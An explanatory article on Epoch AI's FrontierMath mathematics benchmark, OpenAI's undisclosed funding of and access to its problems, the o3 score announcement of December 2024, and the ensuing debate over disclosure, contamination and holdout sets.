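# Epoch AI, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and the disclosure changes that followed

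## FrontierMath and its unnamed funder, up to 20 December 2024

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult, previously unpublished mathematics problems, used to score and compare AI models. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. OpenAI paid for the work, owned the problems it had commissioned and could read most of them with their solutions. Epoch did not publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. It did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them until January 2025, when it also apologised. Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying when they wrote the problems.

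The main issues were how far to trust a company's score on a test it has the answers to, and what Epoch owed the people who wrote the test.

### Epoch AI and the case for a private test

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data and publishes research on where AI is heading. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director describes its mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. The group started in April 2022 as Epoch. In its impact report for that year, Epoch reported 13 staff and a first grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it provided Epoch with legal status and administrative support.

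Open Philanthropy was by far Epoch's largest funder in these years. By April 2023 it had given just over $9 million, according to the grants listed in Epoch's *Our Funding*, which uses the grantmaker's present name, Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor of the period, Carl Shulman, gave $100,000. Open Philanthropy filed its first grant, in *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, under potential risks from advanced AI. A mathematician who looked Epoch up in mid-2024 would therefore have seen a charity funded mainly by a grantmaker concerned with AI safety, and would have had little reason to connect it with OpenAI.

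Epoch wanted a private benchmark because public ones become less reliable over time. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Once a test and its answers are online, they can end up in that text, and a model may then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* compares it to handing the model a cheat sheet. Training on problems very similar to those in the test also inflates a score, even if none are word-for-word copies.

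By late 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of school and competition problems. In posts quoted in VentureBeat's *AI's math problem*, Epoch attributed this partly to contamination, the presence of test problems in training data. The models had also become good at such problems. A new benchmark therefore had to be much harder, and its problems had to stay off the internet.

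### How FrontierMath works

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) set out the benchmark's design in *FrontierMath*, the announcement of 8 November. Every problem must be original and unpublished, with a definite answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. A short script can compare such an answer with the known one, whereas marking a proof takes expert judgement. During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code to try out ideas. In Epoch's current procedure, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model then submits a small Python function that returns the answer and has 30 seconds to run.

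A correct answer on FrontierMath is good evidence of a correct method, but not proof, because a model might have guessed. To make guessing harder, Epoch asked for problems with large numbers or complicated objects as answers, so that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts, but they did not catch all of them. Live Science quotes a passage from the accompanying paper in which Epoch's researchers admit that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one of the problems the models got right.

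In one of the sample problems Epoch published, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. In another, the solver must find a prime p that makes a certain sequence of integers continuous in the p-adic sense, where two numbers count as close if their difference is divisible by a high power of p. Evan Chen, a coach for the International Mathematical Olympiad, pointed out in a blog post that FrontierMath problems draw on the specialised knowledge and heavy calculation that olympiad problems avoid. eWeek reported his view that solvers implement an algorithm instead of writing a proof.

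The base set has three levels of difficulty, Tiers 1–3. Roughly 25% of the problems belong to Tier 1, 50% to Tier 2 and 25% to Tier 3. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes the levels as undergraduate, graduate and research mathematics, although the undergraduate level here is closer to an olympiad than to a homework sheet. (A harder Tier 4 followed in 2025.)

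The proportions matter for reading any score, because a model could in principle reach 25% without solving a single research-level problem. Besiroglu and colleagues did not give the split in their announcement, and the praise they quoted from Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, was about research-level problems. Tao called the ones he saw "extremely challenging", and Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Readers could easily conclude that the whole set was that hard.

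Epoch also had other mathematicians review each problem, and gave a random sample a second review. About 1 in 20 of the sampled problems needed correction, which Besiroglu and colleagues thought comparable to other major benchmarks. That estimate proved far too low when Epoch AI released a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, counting Tier 4.

Epoch's first results covered six models, tested on the 22 October 2024 version of FrontierMath. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 2% of the problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o each solved 1%, and xAI's Grok-2 Beta solved none. Epoch's researchers warned that, with so few correct answers, a single lucky solution could change the ranking. The headline figure in November 2024 was "under 2%", which became the baseline for what OpenAI announced six weeks later.

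### Writing the problems

More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, writers of olympiad questions and Fields medallists. The work went quickly. Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who became the project's lead mathematician, only in September 2024, when he had just finished a doctorate in mathematics. An earlier pilot had received money from the investor Nat Friedman.

Contributors reportedly earned between $300 and $1,000 for each problem. Epoch offered the same rates in a 2024 job advert, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, for an unnamed "novel mathematical problem-solving benchmark". Full-time authors would also get a flat $2,000 a month. Epoch expected each of them to write 30 to 100 questions over the project and to make around $10,000 a month. The advert asked for doctorate-level mathematics and did not mention a funder.

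It covered secrecy in detail, though. The questions and answers could not appear anywhere that might feed a future model's training data, so authors had to avoid any platform that could store them on third-party servers. Epoch AI named Slack, Discord and Google Drive. FrontierMath's contributors worked under similar rules. Epoch told them not to use Overleaf, the online editor in which many mathematicians write their papers, or Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, and not to discuss the problems by email. They also signed non-disclosure agreements.

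These precautions against contamination were sensible, though somewhat inconvenient for contributors. Epoch forbade contributors to put drafts on Google Drive in case a technology company's servers kept a copy, so they would naturally assume that no AI company was going to receive the finished problems. But Epoch's agreement with OpenAI gave the company access to them.

### What people thought "unpublished" meant

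Epoch presented FrontierMath in November as "eliminating data contamination concerns", and journalists repeated the assurance. VentureBeat reported that the problems were new, unpublished and "specifically crafted to prevent data leakage". eWeek said they were kept unpublished to remove contamination concerns, and Ars Technica reported that they were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

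Most people seem to have inferred that last step. According to a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays this account. It is one person's impression, and nobody surveyed the mathematicians. But it fits the rules they worked under, and Epoch later conceded that many of them had not known about the sponsorship. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, without saying which.

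Even if only Epoch had run the benchmark, there would have been a small risk of the problems leaking. To test a model that a company keeps on its own computers, Epoch has to send the text of each problem to those computers, and the company could in theory recover the problems from its logs. People who followed the subject knew this and mostly thought it unlikely. The company would not get the solutions this way, so its position would be very different from that of a company that had both the problems and the solutions, with time to study them.

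Epoch's November publicity correctly described the problems as unpublished, and the announcement did not promise that no AI company had a copy. The assurance was reasonable for models from Google, Anthropic or xAI but too strong for OpenAI's, because a developer that has a copy of a problem can decide how to use it even if the problem is kept off the web. Readers in November could not tell that OpenAI's models differed from the others in this respect, because Epoch had not said that OpenAI was involved.

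The announcement now ends with thanks to OpenAI, followed by a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch added both after publication.

### 20 December 2024

On 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of product announcements, OpenAI presented o3, the newest of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The livestream, which Willison (2024) covered in *Live blog*, consisted mostly of benchmark results. OpenAI opened the model only to researchers who applied to test its safety, so hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check the results.

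According to a transcript kept by Coconote, OpenAI introduced FrontierMath as "the toughest mathematical benchmark out there" in a segment led by Mark Chen, then its senior vice president of research. The company said the problems were novel and unpublished, and that every available model scored under 2% on them. It then reported that o3 had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%.

The jump was startling, but the result was not directly comparable with Epoch's November runs. OpenAI said it had used "aggressive" test-time settings, which let the model use a great deal of computation on each problem. The bar on OpenAI's chart had two shades. Viewers took the darker part, at about 7%, to be the score for a single attempt, but OpenAI did not explain the difference that day. It also did not give results by tier, so nobody could tell how many of the solved problems came from the easiest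 quarter.

OpenAI also ran the FrontierMath test of o3 itself, which it could do because it had the problems and the answers. Nobody from Epoch had verified the score. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, OpenAI brought Greg Kamradt from the foundation behind the test onto the same broadcast, and he said that the foundation had verified o3's score. Glazer wrote in January that he believed OpenAI had reported its FrontierMath result accurately, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test, which it did in 2025. FrontierMath's designers had set out to rule out contamination, but for this score the public had to trust OpenAI that there was none.

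Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on the same day. The FrontierMath paper had been on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, since 7 November. Its first four versions did not mention OpenAI. The fifth added the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, also thanked OpenAI on Twitter that day.

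The new version of the paper appeared about seven hours before the o3 stream began, in the early morning in San Francisco. An early account placed it just after the announcement, which would make it look like a reaction, but its author had guessed the order from the shared date and withdrew the claim after checking the times. The corrected order agrees with what Epoch wrote in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI, whose permission it needed under their agreement, had allowed it to disclose the connection before the announcement. In practice, the connection still became public only on the day OpenAI wanted to talk about FrontierMath, and only to people who read the paper's acknowledgements.

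Readers could not tell from that one sentence whether "support" meant money, free use of OpenAI's models or technical advice. Nor could they know that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, or that it could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI admitted in January that it "didn't clarify the data access and ownership agreement" in December. These facts were important for judging o3's score of 25.2%. Plenty of sound research has a corporate sponsor, but a sponsor's access to the solutions raises the question of how it used them.

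The Decoder, citing the LessWrong post, reported that mathematicians who had written the problems still did not know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement.

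## Epoch's apology and its changing account, January 2025

Epoch explained its arrangement with OpenAI only after one of its contractors complained publicly. Over the weekend of 18–19 January 2025, the contractor, under the username "meemi", wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that many people working on it had not known. Epoch's staff responded in online comments that weekend, then in a Twitter thread on 23 January and a post on Epoch's website. Each response gave new information, but the responses were not always consistent.

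### From the complaint to the blog post

In the post, meemi mainly complained that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI while they were writing problems, and had not written to them on 20 December either, when it thanked OpenAI in the paper. Even some of the paper's named authors did not know about OpenAI, meemi believed. The post also included a rumour that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which means checking how well a model was doing. Until then, neither Epoch nor OpenAI had said publicly that OpenAI had any of the material.

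Besiroglu replied beneath the post, calling the lack of openness a mistake. In a passage that The Decoder quoted, he wrote that Epoch "should have pushed harder" for the ability to be transparent, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems". He confirmed that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, but said it had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some readers immediately wanted that agreement in writing. He attributed Epoch's silence to the contract, which he said had, until around the o3 launch, prevented it from revealing who the funder was or what data OpenAI could see.

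Glazer commented separately on Reddit, and the economist Paul Romer quotes the comment in full in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Glazer wrote that OpenAI "funded this and has the dataset", and that this had allowed it to run its own test of o3. Epoch had not yet verified the 25% result and was still developing a holdout set, a group of problems kept from OpenAI, to do so. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate, because he believed OpenAI had not trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie about its internal tests.

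Glazer's comment confirmed part of meemi's rumour, since OpenAI had the problems and had run o3 on them. Glazer did not discuss whether OpenAI had also used test scores during development to choose between model designs or training runs.

By 21 January, Fortune had covered the story. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had "apparently instructed" Epoch not to tell anyone about the funding until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it used its access to FrontierMath when training o3, but had not received an answer.

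Besiroglu apologised again in his thread of 23 January, this time giving details of the agreement. Epoch published a longer version on its website at about the same time, and Romer links to an archived copy from the morning of 24 January. This was the first time Epoch said publicly that OpenAI owned the problems. Neither Besiroglu's first reply nor Glazer's comment had mentioned ownership.

In the post, Epoch AI admitted that its communication with contributors "should have been more systematic and transparent", but did not explain what had gone wrong. A commenter on LessWrong, who put the number of mathematicians at about 100, suggested an innocent explanation, that the people recruiting them may not have been the people negotiating with OpenAI. Perhaps nobody had the job of passing the information on. But Epoch sent its contractors non-disclosure agreements and detailed rules about which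 websites to avoid, so it could also have included a sentence about the sponsor.

### The terms Epoch disclosed

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which Epoch AI described as the core of the benchmark, and owned all of them. It had access to the problem statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch said, reasonably, that clients typically own commissioned work, but nobody outside the arrangement had known that FrontierMath was commissioned, and in November it had looked like a research institute's own test.

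The post also explained that the OpenAI "support" Epoch had mentioned in December meant money and technical expertise. Epoch had approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to provide them. Epoch did not state the sum. One outsider roughly estimated it at $400,000 to $2 million from the rates in Epoch's job adverts, but assumed about a thousand problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI had ordered.

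Epoch also mentioned in a footnote, "for full disclosure", that Nat Friedman had funded the pilot. Someone who had advised on the pilot had already mentioned this in the online discussion. This person recalled that the pilot had focused on olympiad problems and that their main advice had been to move to research-level ones.

Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, so it could report a poor result for an OpenAI model even though OpenAI owned the test. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. Epoch could test models from Google or Anthropic, but those companies could not get the problems from Epoch and run the benchmark in-house, as OpenAI had done with o3, without consent from OpenAI, their competitor. An outside mathematician would have needed the same consent to check the problems for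 errors.

Epoch did not describe any limits on what OpenAI could do with its copy. The post omitted the verbal agreement about training that Besiroglu had mentioned a few days earlier.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received permission before the o3 announcement in December. It did not explain why OpenAI took about six weeks, or whether OpenAI had refused at first. Epoch launched the benchmark before OpenAI agreed. It could have waited for an answer, or left out the claim about "eliminating data contamination concerns", which it knew was open to question for one of the companies whose models it was testing.

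### What the contract prevented

Besiroglu had written that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source. A few days later, Epoch AI wrote in the blog post that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. These statements seem at first to contradict each other.

Both statements can be true if the restriction was on naming OpenAI. Epoch could then have told a mathematician that "an AI company" was paying, without saying which one. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from a lab, without naming it. He presumably would not have volunteered this if he thought it breached the contract.

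The contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to contributors, but Epoch could still have told all of them that an AI company was the sponsor. It told only some, and many heard nothing about the sponsor. With that information, a mathematician who did not want to help an AI company could have turned the work down. Others could have asked what the company would receive and drawn their own conclusions if Epoch refused to answer.

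It is less clear whether Epoch could have told contributors that the sponsor would get their solutions. Besiroglu wrote that the contract also covered OpenAI's access to the data. In the blog post, Epoch mentioned only the sponsorship as something it had been free to share. If Besiroglu's description was accurate, even contributors who knew that a lab was paying may not have known that it would receive their work, which would have been an important omission.

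The two accounts also differ about the timing. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that the contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding until the o3 launch, and early press reports, including The Decoder's, described it that way. According to the blog post, Epoch could have disclosed the funding whenever OpenAI gave permission. This makes OpenAI more responsible for the delay than a fixed date would, since it had received a request before the November launch. But Epoch had agreed to let its sponsor decide, and Besiroglu conceded that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

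The contract also does not explain why Epoch did not tell the contributors about OpenAI after 20 December, when it was free to name the company. They had to find the acknowledgement themselves or, a month later, read about it on a forum.

### The holdout set

A holdout set offers a way to check a sponsor's score. If a model does much better on problems the company has seen than on similar ones it has not seen, the company's access has probably helped. Epoch's descriptions of its holdout set changed several times in five weeks.

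On 20 December, according to meemi, Besiroglu said on Twitter that the holdout set was independently funded. In his January reply, which Meyer quoted, he called it an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set, although most readers would take Besiroglu's description to mean that it already existed and that OpenAI had not seen any of it. Glazer also wrote that OpenAI would have no "prior exposure to these problems". In its later blog post, Epoch AI described 50 problems it was still "finalizing". OpenAI would own these as well, and would receive the statements but not the solutions.

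Epoch's last account is hard to reconcile with the first. Epoch wrote that OpenAI would own the 50 problems because it had commissioned them, which does not sound like independent funding. Epoch may have planned a separate set in December and later dropped the idea, or Besiroglu may have been imprecise. In the post, Epoch did not mention the earlier description. Glazer's plan also changed, since OpenAI would now see the problems in advance.

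A company that has the statement of a problem but not its solution cannot train a model on the official answer or automatically mark the model's attempts against it. Withholding the solutions also prevents a file of answers from accidentally ending up in the training data. Withholding them is weaker protection against a company determined to cheat. As Romer pointed out, if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them too. The problems typically take experts hours or days, so solving 50 of them would not be a large expense for OpenAI. The safeguard therefore depended partly on OpenAI choosing not to pay for solutions.

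Epoch gave more detail in the conflict-of-interest statement that it added to the November announcement. There, Besiroglu and colleagues explain that the 50 solutions are "randomly withheld" from those in a forthcoming version of the benchmark. Random selection is a good idea, because it should make the withheld problems about as hard as the others in the same batch. Fifty is still a small number. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 would have to be about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A modest advantage from having the solutions could easily go unnoticed. (The finished set was about the same size: going by the figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch withholds the solutions to 53 of 290 problems.)

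The statement also helps interpret o3's score of 25.2%. It calls the version with the withheld solutions "FrontierMath_XX-XX-25", with placeholders for the day and month, so that version was due in 2025. OpenAI had access to every problem statement and solution in the earlier versions, so when it tested o3 in December 2024, it had the answers to all the problems it could have used. Besiroglu's remark in January about an unseen set therefore gave no reassurance about that result, although readers could easily have thought it did.

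### What Epoch promised

OpenAI had already commissioned another, harder set of problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch wrote that it would improve its disclosure practices for this project and future work. The table lists each commitment in the blog post, whom it was for, and when Epoch was to meet it.

| What Epoch promised | For whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clear information about industry sponsorship and data access agreements | The public and all future contributors | "From the outset", for the harder problems and future work |
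| Access to information about industry funding and data access agreements | All contributors | Before they take part |
| Proactive public disclosure of benchmark sponsorship and data access agreements | The public | "Going forward", with no separate deadline |
| Individual contact, to address questions and concerns | Mathematicians who had already contributed | Already under way in January 2025 |

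These promises are fairly specific, and people can check most of them. Epoch would break the first one if it announced a benchmark and named the industry sponsor weeks later. The promise to contributors is a little looser, because Epoch said it would make sure they "have access to" the information, and a link in a long contract might satisfy that.

In his reply on LessWrong, Besiroglu had written that Epoch would strive to give contributors clearer information about "funding sources, data access, and usage purposes". The blog post covers funding and access but not usage, so a contributor could learn that a company will receive the problems without learning whether it may train on them or use them to guide development. Epoch also did not promise to disclose how much a sponsor pays, and it did not explicitly mention ownership, although ownership was one of the main things it had just disclosed.

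Epoch also did not rule out signing another contract like the one with OpenAI, under which it needed the sponsor's permission to name the sponsor. With such a contract, it could keep its promise only if the sponsor gave permission before the work started. In practice, Epoch would have to settle this during negotiations, as Besiroglu thought it should have done with OpenAI.

Epoch also did not promise to keep future benchmarks away from AI companies. It remained free to make such arrangements as long as it disclosed them. When a LessWrong user asked about a computer-use benchmark that Epoch was developing, an employee guessed that it would stay entirely private, as far as that was feasible, but added that this was not a public commitment. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its current list of donors and clients, still commits the organisation to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements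 with industry", but sets no deadline for doing so.

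## Objections from mathematicians and LessWrong, and the replies

Better disclosure would have answered only some of the objections raised in January 2025. Some contributors might not have wanted to help an AI company at all, and some readers doubted that OpenAI would keep a promise about how it used the problems. Others did not mind OpenAI's money or access and were angry only that Epoch had hidden them.

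### The contributors' choice

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported on Twitter that six significant contributors to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken part if they had known, which is weaker than saying they would have refused. Six is also a small share of the 60 to 100 people who worked on the benchmark, and contributors with a complaint were probably more willing to talk to her. But Epoch admitted that many contributors had been unaware of the sponsorship, so Hong's claim that the six did not know about the access is easy to believe.

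A commenter on meemi's post suggested that some contributors may have joined because they were worried about advanced AI and saw the benchmark as a way for the public to notice when models were becoming dangerously capable. Those contributors would not have wanted to give an AI company a tool for making its models more capable. meemi also raised the issue of pay, but considered it relatively minor. Many people will work for less for a nonprofit than for a company like OpenAI, so some contributors might have asked for more money had they known OpenAI was funding the work. If so, OpenAI received a discount they had meant for a nonprofit.

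Lionel Levine, one of the few contributors to comment under his own name, was less troubled. He had guessed from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, and OpenAI seemed the obvious candidate. He thought the work did less for safety, relative to how much it advanced AI, than his other research, and he drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. In hindsight he was glad he had stayed because he learned a lot from working on something with a direct impact, though he could not tell whether that impact was good or bad.

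Levine's account shows that an attentive contributor could work out roughly what was going on. It also supports the objection. He nearly withdrew because of what he guessed, and contributors who did not guess had no chance to consider it.

Epoch hardly contested this objection. Besiroglu wrote that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work". Epoch then contacted them individually, but OpenAI already had the problems. In its blog post, Epoch did not offer to remove the work of anyone who objected, and it probably could not have without OpenAI's agreement, because OpenAI owned the problems.

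### How access can help without training

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but several commenters were more concerned that OpenAI could use the benchmark to guide development.

AI developers find many improvements by trial and error. A team might have several ideas for changing a model's design or training data. It trains a small model with each change, because small models cost less to train, and runs them all on the same test. It keeps the changes that raise the score, drops the others, and repeats the process on a larger scale. Researchers call this hill climbing, because each step goes in whichever direction raises the score. During a long training run, the team also saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, which it can test to see whether the run is going well or to choose which copy to release.

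The researchers learn from the test problems which changes to keep, so after dozens of such decisions the test has helped shape the final model, even though the model itself learns nothing from the problems in this process.

To work this way, a developer needs to be able to run the test at any time. If only Epoch had the problems, it would mostly test models around their release, and the developer would get a single score after making most of its decisions. One commenter on meemi's post wrote that evaluating the final model "tells you where you got to", while evaluating many small models and checkpoints helps a developer get further, faster.

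A post by the LessWrong user 7vik, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, described a more specific use for the benchmark. Some reasoning systems use a second model, called a process reward model, to grade each step of an attempted solution. Such a grader is hard to test on advanced mathematics because few hard problems come with reliable solutions. FrontierMath could have provided such problems. 7vik did not claim that OpenAI had used it this way, only that a promise not to train on the problems would not rule it out.

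Repeated testing can also inflate a score. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on 300 problems, and each version would solve 25% of similar problems on average. Luck typically moves a score on a test that size by two or three percentage points. If the company releases the version that scores best and reports its score, that score might be about 29%, with about four points due to luck. In practice the effect would usually be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Repeated testing could not come close to explaining a jump from 2% to 25%.

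FrontierMath was also not an ideal test for hill climbing in 2024. The best public models solved under 2% of the problems, so small experimental models would have solved almost none, and their scores would have been too close to zero to show which version was better. The test would have become more useful as models improved.

### OpenAI's denial and other replies

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, responded on Twitter around the time of Besiroglu's 23 January thread. bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, copied out much of the statement. McAleese wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3" and had not trained on the problems or on any data derived from them, inspired by them or aimed at the benchmark. McAleese was "extremely confident" of this because OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing the training data, and had looked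 at o3's results only after choosing which checkpoint to announce.

This is more informative than a plain denial because, if OpenAI did things in that order, the problems could not have been in o3's training data and the scores could not have influenced the choice of checkpoint. It also answers some of the questions that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had asked a few days earlier. Meyer quoted him asking whether OpenAI had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material, or had used it to generate further training data. Marcus also asked about the business arrangements, which McAleese's statement did not address.

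The statement covers only o1 and o3, so it gives no assurance about later models. It also leaves open whether OpenAI tried several test-time settings on the chosen checkpoint before reporting 25.2%. OpenAI published no records to support the order of events, so outsiders had to take an employee's word for it.

meemi, who had passed on the rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, responded that if McAleese was right, spreading it had been wrong and misleading. But meemi still expected OpenAI to use FrontierMath to guide the development of future models. McAleese had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable", and meemi could think of only two main ways in which they might be valuable to a company, marketing and guiding development. OpenAI would get the marketing value whether or not it owned the problems. meemi invited readers to suggest other uses. There are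 some, such as deciding whether a model is ready to announce or needs extra safety testing, but a company could do most of this with scores from Epoch.

Another commenter found the denial plausible because of the timing. Mathematicians had started writing the problems only about three months before OpenAI announced o3, so OpenAI had little time to use them. This is a good argument about o3, but it does not apply to models that OpenAI developed later.

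Some people doubted that access mattered much. In the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one reader asked why OpenAI could not simply set aside some of its own training problems as a test, or hire mathematicians to write new ones, since either would have delayed it only a little. The author agreed about the delay, but thought that problems taken from the training data would be less effective, and added that OpenAI would have had to find mathematicians equally willing to work for it directly. OpenAI could certainly have paid for a similar test under its own name, but some of FrontierMath's contributors might not have consented to work on it.

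A commenter on meemi's post guessed that the benefit of informing the world about AI progress outweighed the harm from any modest speedup in AI development that FrontierMath caused. This person thought that when very powerful AI arrives matters less than how quickly AI improves once it is close to that point, and did not see how FrontierMath would affect that pace. The opposing commenter thought there was less than a 15% chance that the trade was worth making, and argued that the information would do little good because Epoch avoided talking publicly about the risks of AI.

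Epoch's position is closer to the first view. It now says that its staff are divided on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organisation is neutral. It chooses projects mainly to improve public understanding, but accepts that some may advance AI, and mentions its partnership with OpenAI in that context. This policy is defensible for a research institute, but a mathematician worried about AI might have declined to work for one that held it, so contributors needed to know about it in advance.

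### A verbal promise

One of the first commenters to reply to Besiroglu told him to get OpenAI's verbal promise in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Another asked Epoch to state clearly whether the promise also ruled out internal testing to improve models and, if it did, why OpenAI needed the data at all.

One of the contributors replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either. The contributor did not know how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it, and pointed out that people often train on data without noticing. The first commenter agreed but still thought a written agreement would be worth having, because OpenAI's willingness to sign would be a mildly interesting signal and the company would face more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed that it had broken a signed agreement.

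A written agreement would also have made the promise clearer. Besiroglu said the materials would "not be used in model training". This might forbid training only on the exact problems or also on altered versions of them, and it might or might not cover tests that guide development. bruce asked how confident Epoch was that OpenAI would keep the promise, both in a technical sense and in a broader one, and what Epoch had done to get a stronger commitment before signing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* recommended that future agreements state in writing how a company may use the data for training, validation and evaluation. Epoch's contract with OpenAI covered ownership, access and publicity, so it is odd that the promise about training was only verbal.

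Ericson (2025) started a discussion of the affair, *Open open benchmarks*, on a chat forum about machine learning and theorem proving. In it, Jason Rute, an AI researcher who acknowledged his own conflicts of interest, argued that critics were being "way too hard" on Epoch, although he agreed it had made a huge mistake. He pointed out that people had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to train directly on other mathematics tests, even though some of those tests, like MATH, were public and the companies could have trained on them at any time. He did not see why early access to FrontierMath should change this, and he expected o3's result to more or less hold up.

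Joseph Myers, another participant in the discussion that Ericson started, said people might distrust AI companies because they had trained models on copyrighted work and private data, and because some of their benchmark results had looked overblown on closer inspection. He argued that, after so many cases across the industry, people naturally suspect that a company will train on whatever data it has, though he did not accuse OpenAI of doing so with FrontierMath.

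Rute was right that OpenAI's access did not create a new kind of temptation. But readers can treat high MATH scores with caution because they know the benchmark is public, and Epoch had advertised FrontierMath as a test whose scores would not need that caution.

### Whether OpenAI had a reason to lie

Romer thought Glazer was naive to believe that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its internal tests. He took Glazer to mean that liars eventually get caught and lose more in reputation than they gained by lying. Romer thought science used to work roughly this way. A scientist caught lying about a result would lose their career, so even people who were not especially honest mostly told the truth.

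He argued that technology companies face different incentives. In a market where one company ends up with nearly all the customers, a lie needs to last only until that company has an unbeatable lead. Customers may be disgusted when the truth comes out, but they have nowhere else to go.

For this reason Romer did not think anyone should rely on OpenAI's reputation. He wanted a test the company could not prepare for, and he did not think the planned holdout set qualified, since OpenAI could buy the missing solutions, perhaps even from the people who had written the problems for Epoch. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets every possible exam question ahead of time and plenty of help with the answers, and wrote that it would hardly matter that a few of the questions came without solutions. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer carry out an independent assessment of o3.

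His argument shows that OpenAI could have defeated the safeguard, but not that it did or intended to. Whether the prediction was correct also depends on what counts as an independent test. Epoch ran its own test of o3 later in 2025, but Romer had in mind a stricter one, on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The terms Epoch published in January did not provide for such a test.

The argument about incentives only partly fits OpenAI's situation. OpenAI did not have an unbeatable lead in January 2025. In the same newsletter that covered the FrontierMath affair, Meyer reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have roughly matched o1 with a much cheaper model. Customers who lost trust in OpenAI could have gone elsewhere. OpenAI also expected to release o3 eventually, when outsiders could test it. But an impressive score can attract investors and staff long before anyone checks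 it, so Glazer was too quick to say that there was no incentive.

Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had "deliberately structured" its presentation of o3 to make the model seem closer to human-level AI than it was. He could have been right about that even if every figure was correct.

### Secrecy, and what critics wanted instead

Some critics objected only to the secrecy. One LessWrong commenter did not mind Epoch taking OpenAI's money or OpenAI having the solutions, but had assumed that FrontierMath was a private test and resented that Epoch had concealed the truth. The commenter thought that o3's results were probably uncontaminated, but also that Epoch had made people less likely to trust it in future for very little gain.

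Another commenter first wrote that the affair did not seem like a huge deal. They changed their mind because Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a test that nobody could use for hill climbing, when one company, but not its competitors, could. They still thought the undisclosed funding before o3's launch was relatively minor.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the benchmark, it was "game over for mathematicians". Weeks later, OpenAI announced a score of 25%. In the discussion that Ericson started with a link to a critical post by the mathematician Michael Harris, Buzzard wrote that he had been "tricked" and that the affair was a publicity stunt. A few hours later he added that he did not want an apology and found it "kind of funny".

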